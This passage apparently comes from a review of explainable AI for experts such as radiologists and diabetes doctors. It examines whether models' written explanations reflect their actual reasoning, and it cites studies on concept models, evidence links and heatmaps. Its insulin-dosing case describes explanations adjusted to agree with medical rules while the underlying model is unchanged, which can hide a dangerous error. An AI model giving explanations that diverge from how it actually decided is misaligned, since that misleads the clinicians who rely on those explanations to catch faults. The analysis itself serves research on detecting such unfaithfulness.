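They also found little correlation between a model's alignment scores and its accuracy, and suggest that high-performing models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. That may be true, but the models' written explanations may also differ from their actual reasoning, in which case the scores are weak evidence about that reasoning. One of their ideas for future work is to train models to write better-aligned explanations. Such training could make problems harder to notice, because an odd reason in the text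 is sometimes the only visible sign that something is wrong.

### Four replies to the objection

#### Build the concepts into the decision

If the named concepts determine the answer, the explanation cannot have been invented afterwards. DeepWeave's rules for network attacks come close to this, as does a concept bottleneck that counts yes-or-no signs. This is the most direct reply to the objection, but it covers only the final step. The network still has to detect each concept, and it might report grey patterns because there is a ruler in the image. The diagnosis would then actually be based on a false reason, and the explanation would look as convincing as a correct one.

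An expert can catch some of these errors by checking whether the reported sign is present, because a concept detector that relies on the wrong thing will sometimes report signs that aren't there. Developers can test for such errors more systematically by adding and removing rulers in test images to see whether the score for grey patterns changes.

#### Let the expert correct the concepts

Corrections help if they change the prediction. When a radiologist corrects a concept model's value for bone spurs, the recalculated prediction shows whether that concept mattered.

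Correcting only the explanation can make the problem worse. He, Ying and colleagues did this with their insulin system. Their method fits a weighted sum to the dose model's outputs on altered inputs, much as Kernel SHAP does, but adds penalties for contradicting medical knowledge. In simplified form, it chooses the contributions α that minimise

$$\sum_m w_m\,(\alpha\cdot x_m-y_m)^2+\sum_k\lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha)$$

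where *x* is an altered input, *y* is the dose model's output for it, *w* is a weight and *C* is the penalty for breaking medical rule *k*. The first sum rewards faithfulness and the second rewards alignment. Raising λ gives up some of the first for more of the second.

In one case, doctors had cut a patient's insulin before lunch from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason for a lower dose, which is medically wrong. After the rules were added, the combination became a reason for a higher dose, even though the dose model had not changed.

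If the original explanation was a poor estimate, the rules may have corrected it. But if the dose model was treating the combination wrongly, the rules hid a dangerous error from the doctors best able to recognise it. The share of experts' top reasons that appeared among the system's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, but this doesn't show which happened, because it compares the explanation with the experts, not with the model. It would be safer to use the rules to flag every contradiction and have developers test the dose model on similar cases.

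#### Link each statement to evidence

A link from a statement to the data it describes lets the expert check the statement without having to trust it. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), a study of a tool for diagnosing eye disease, three of four trainee doctors rated links from the text to the matching part of the image as the most helpful feature.

A link's effect on decisions seems to depend on the source it leads to. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers by physicians before and after help from a language model. When a supporting citation accompanied the advice, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. The physicians judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have found it convincing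 because they already believed the answer. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that a citation can make advice seem reliable even when it is wrong.

Explanations that link to the case's own data have done better, though mostly with crowdworkers. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants who could open the analysis steps behind a chatbot's statement about data rated incorrect statements as less accurate than did those who saw program code or no explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, people relied on wrong advice no more when given explanations built from extracts of the evidence than when given no explanation.

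This difference makes sense because a medical article can be correct and still not apply to the patient, while a link to the patient's own scan lets the doctor compare the statement with the scan. But a link, like a test that reproduces a software fault, can support a finding without showing why the detector reported it. Links therefore answer the objection well for someone validating a single flag, but not for someone deciding how far to trust the detector.

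#### Show the raw attribution beside the translation

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested AI explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI suggestion that was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The network chose its diagnosis first and then wrote the text to explain it, in a style learned from radiologists' reports.

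Participants liked the text best and the heatmaps least. But when the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with text alone than with text and a heatmap. Three radiologists had rated how medically accurate each explanation was. When a wrong diagnosis came with relatively accurate text about the X-ray, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the diagnosis than when they saw no explanation.

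The combination worked best when correct diagnoses had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the diagnosis, the combination seemed to lower accuracy by 3.9 points, although this fell just short of significance. Across all the X-rays, the four conditions did not differ significantly.

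Showing the heatmap alongside the text is therefore a useful but partial safeguard against over-reliance on the text. Kayser and colleagues rated medical accuracy, not faithfulness, so they did not test whether the heatmap helped readers notice when the text misdescribed the network. The heatmap may also misrepresent the network. As with MIN_TTL in network alerts, the raw explanation helps only readers who can recognise what is odd in it.
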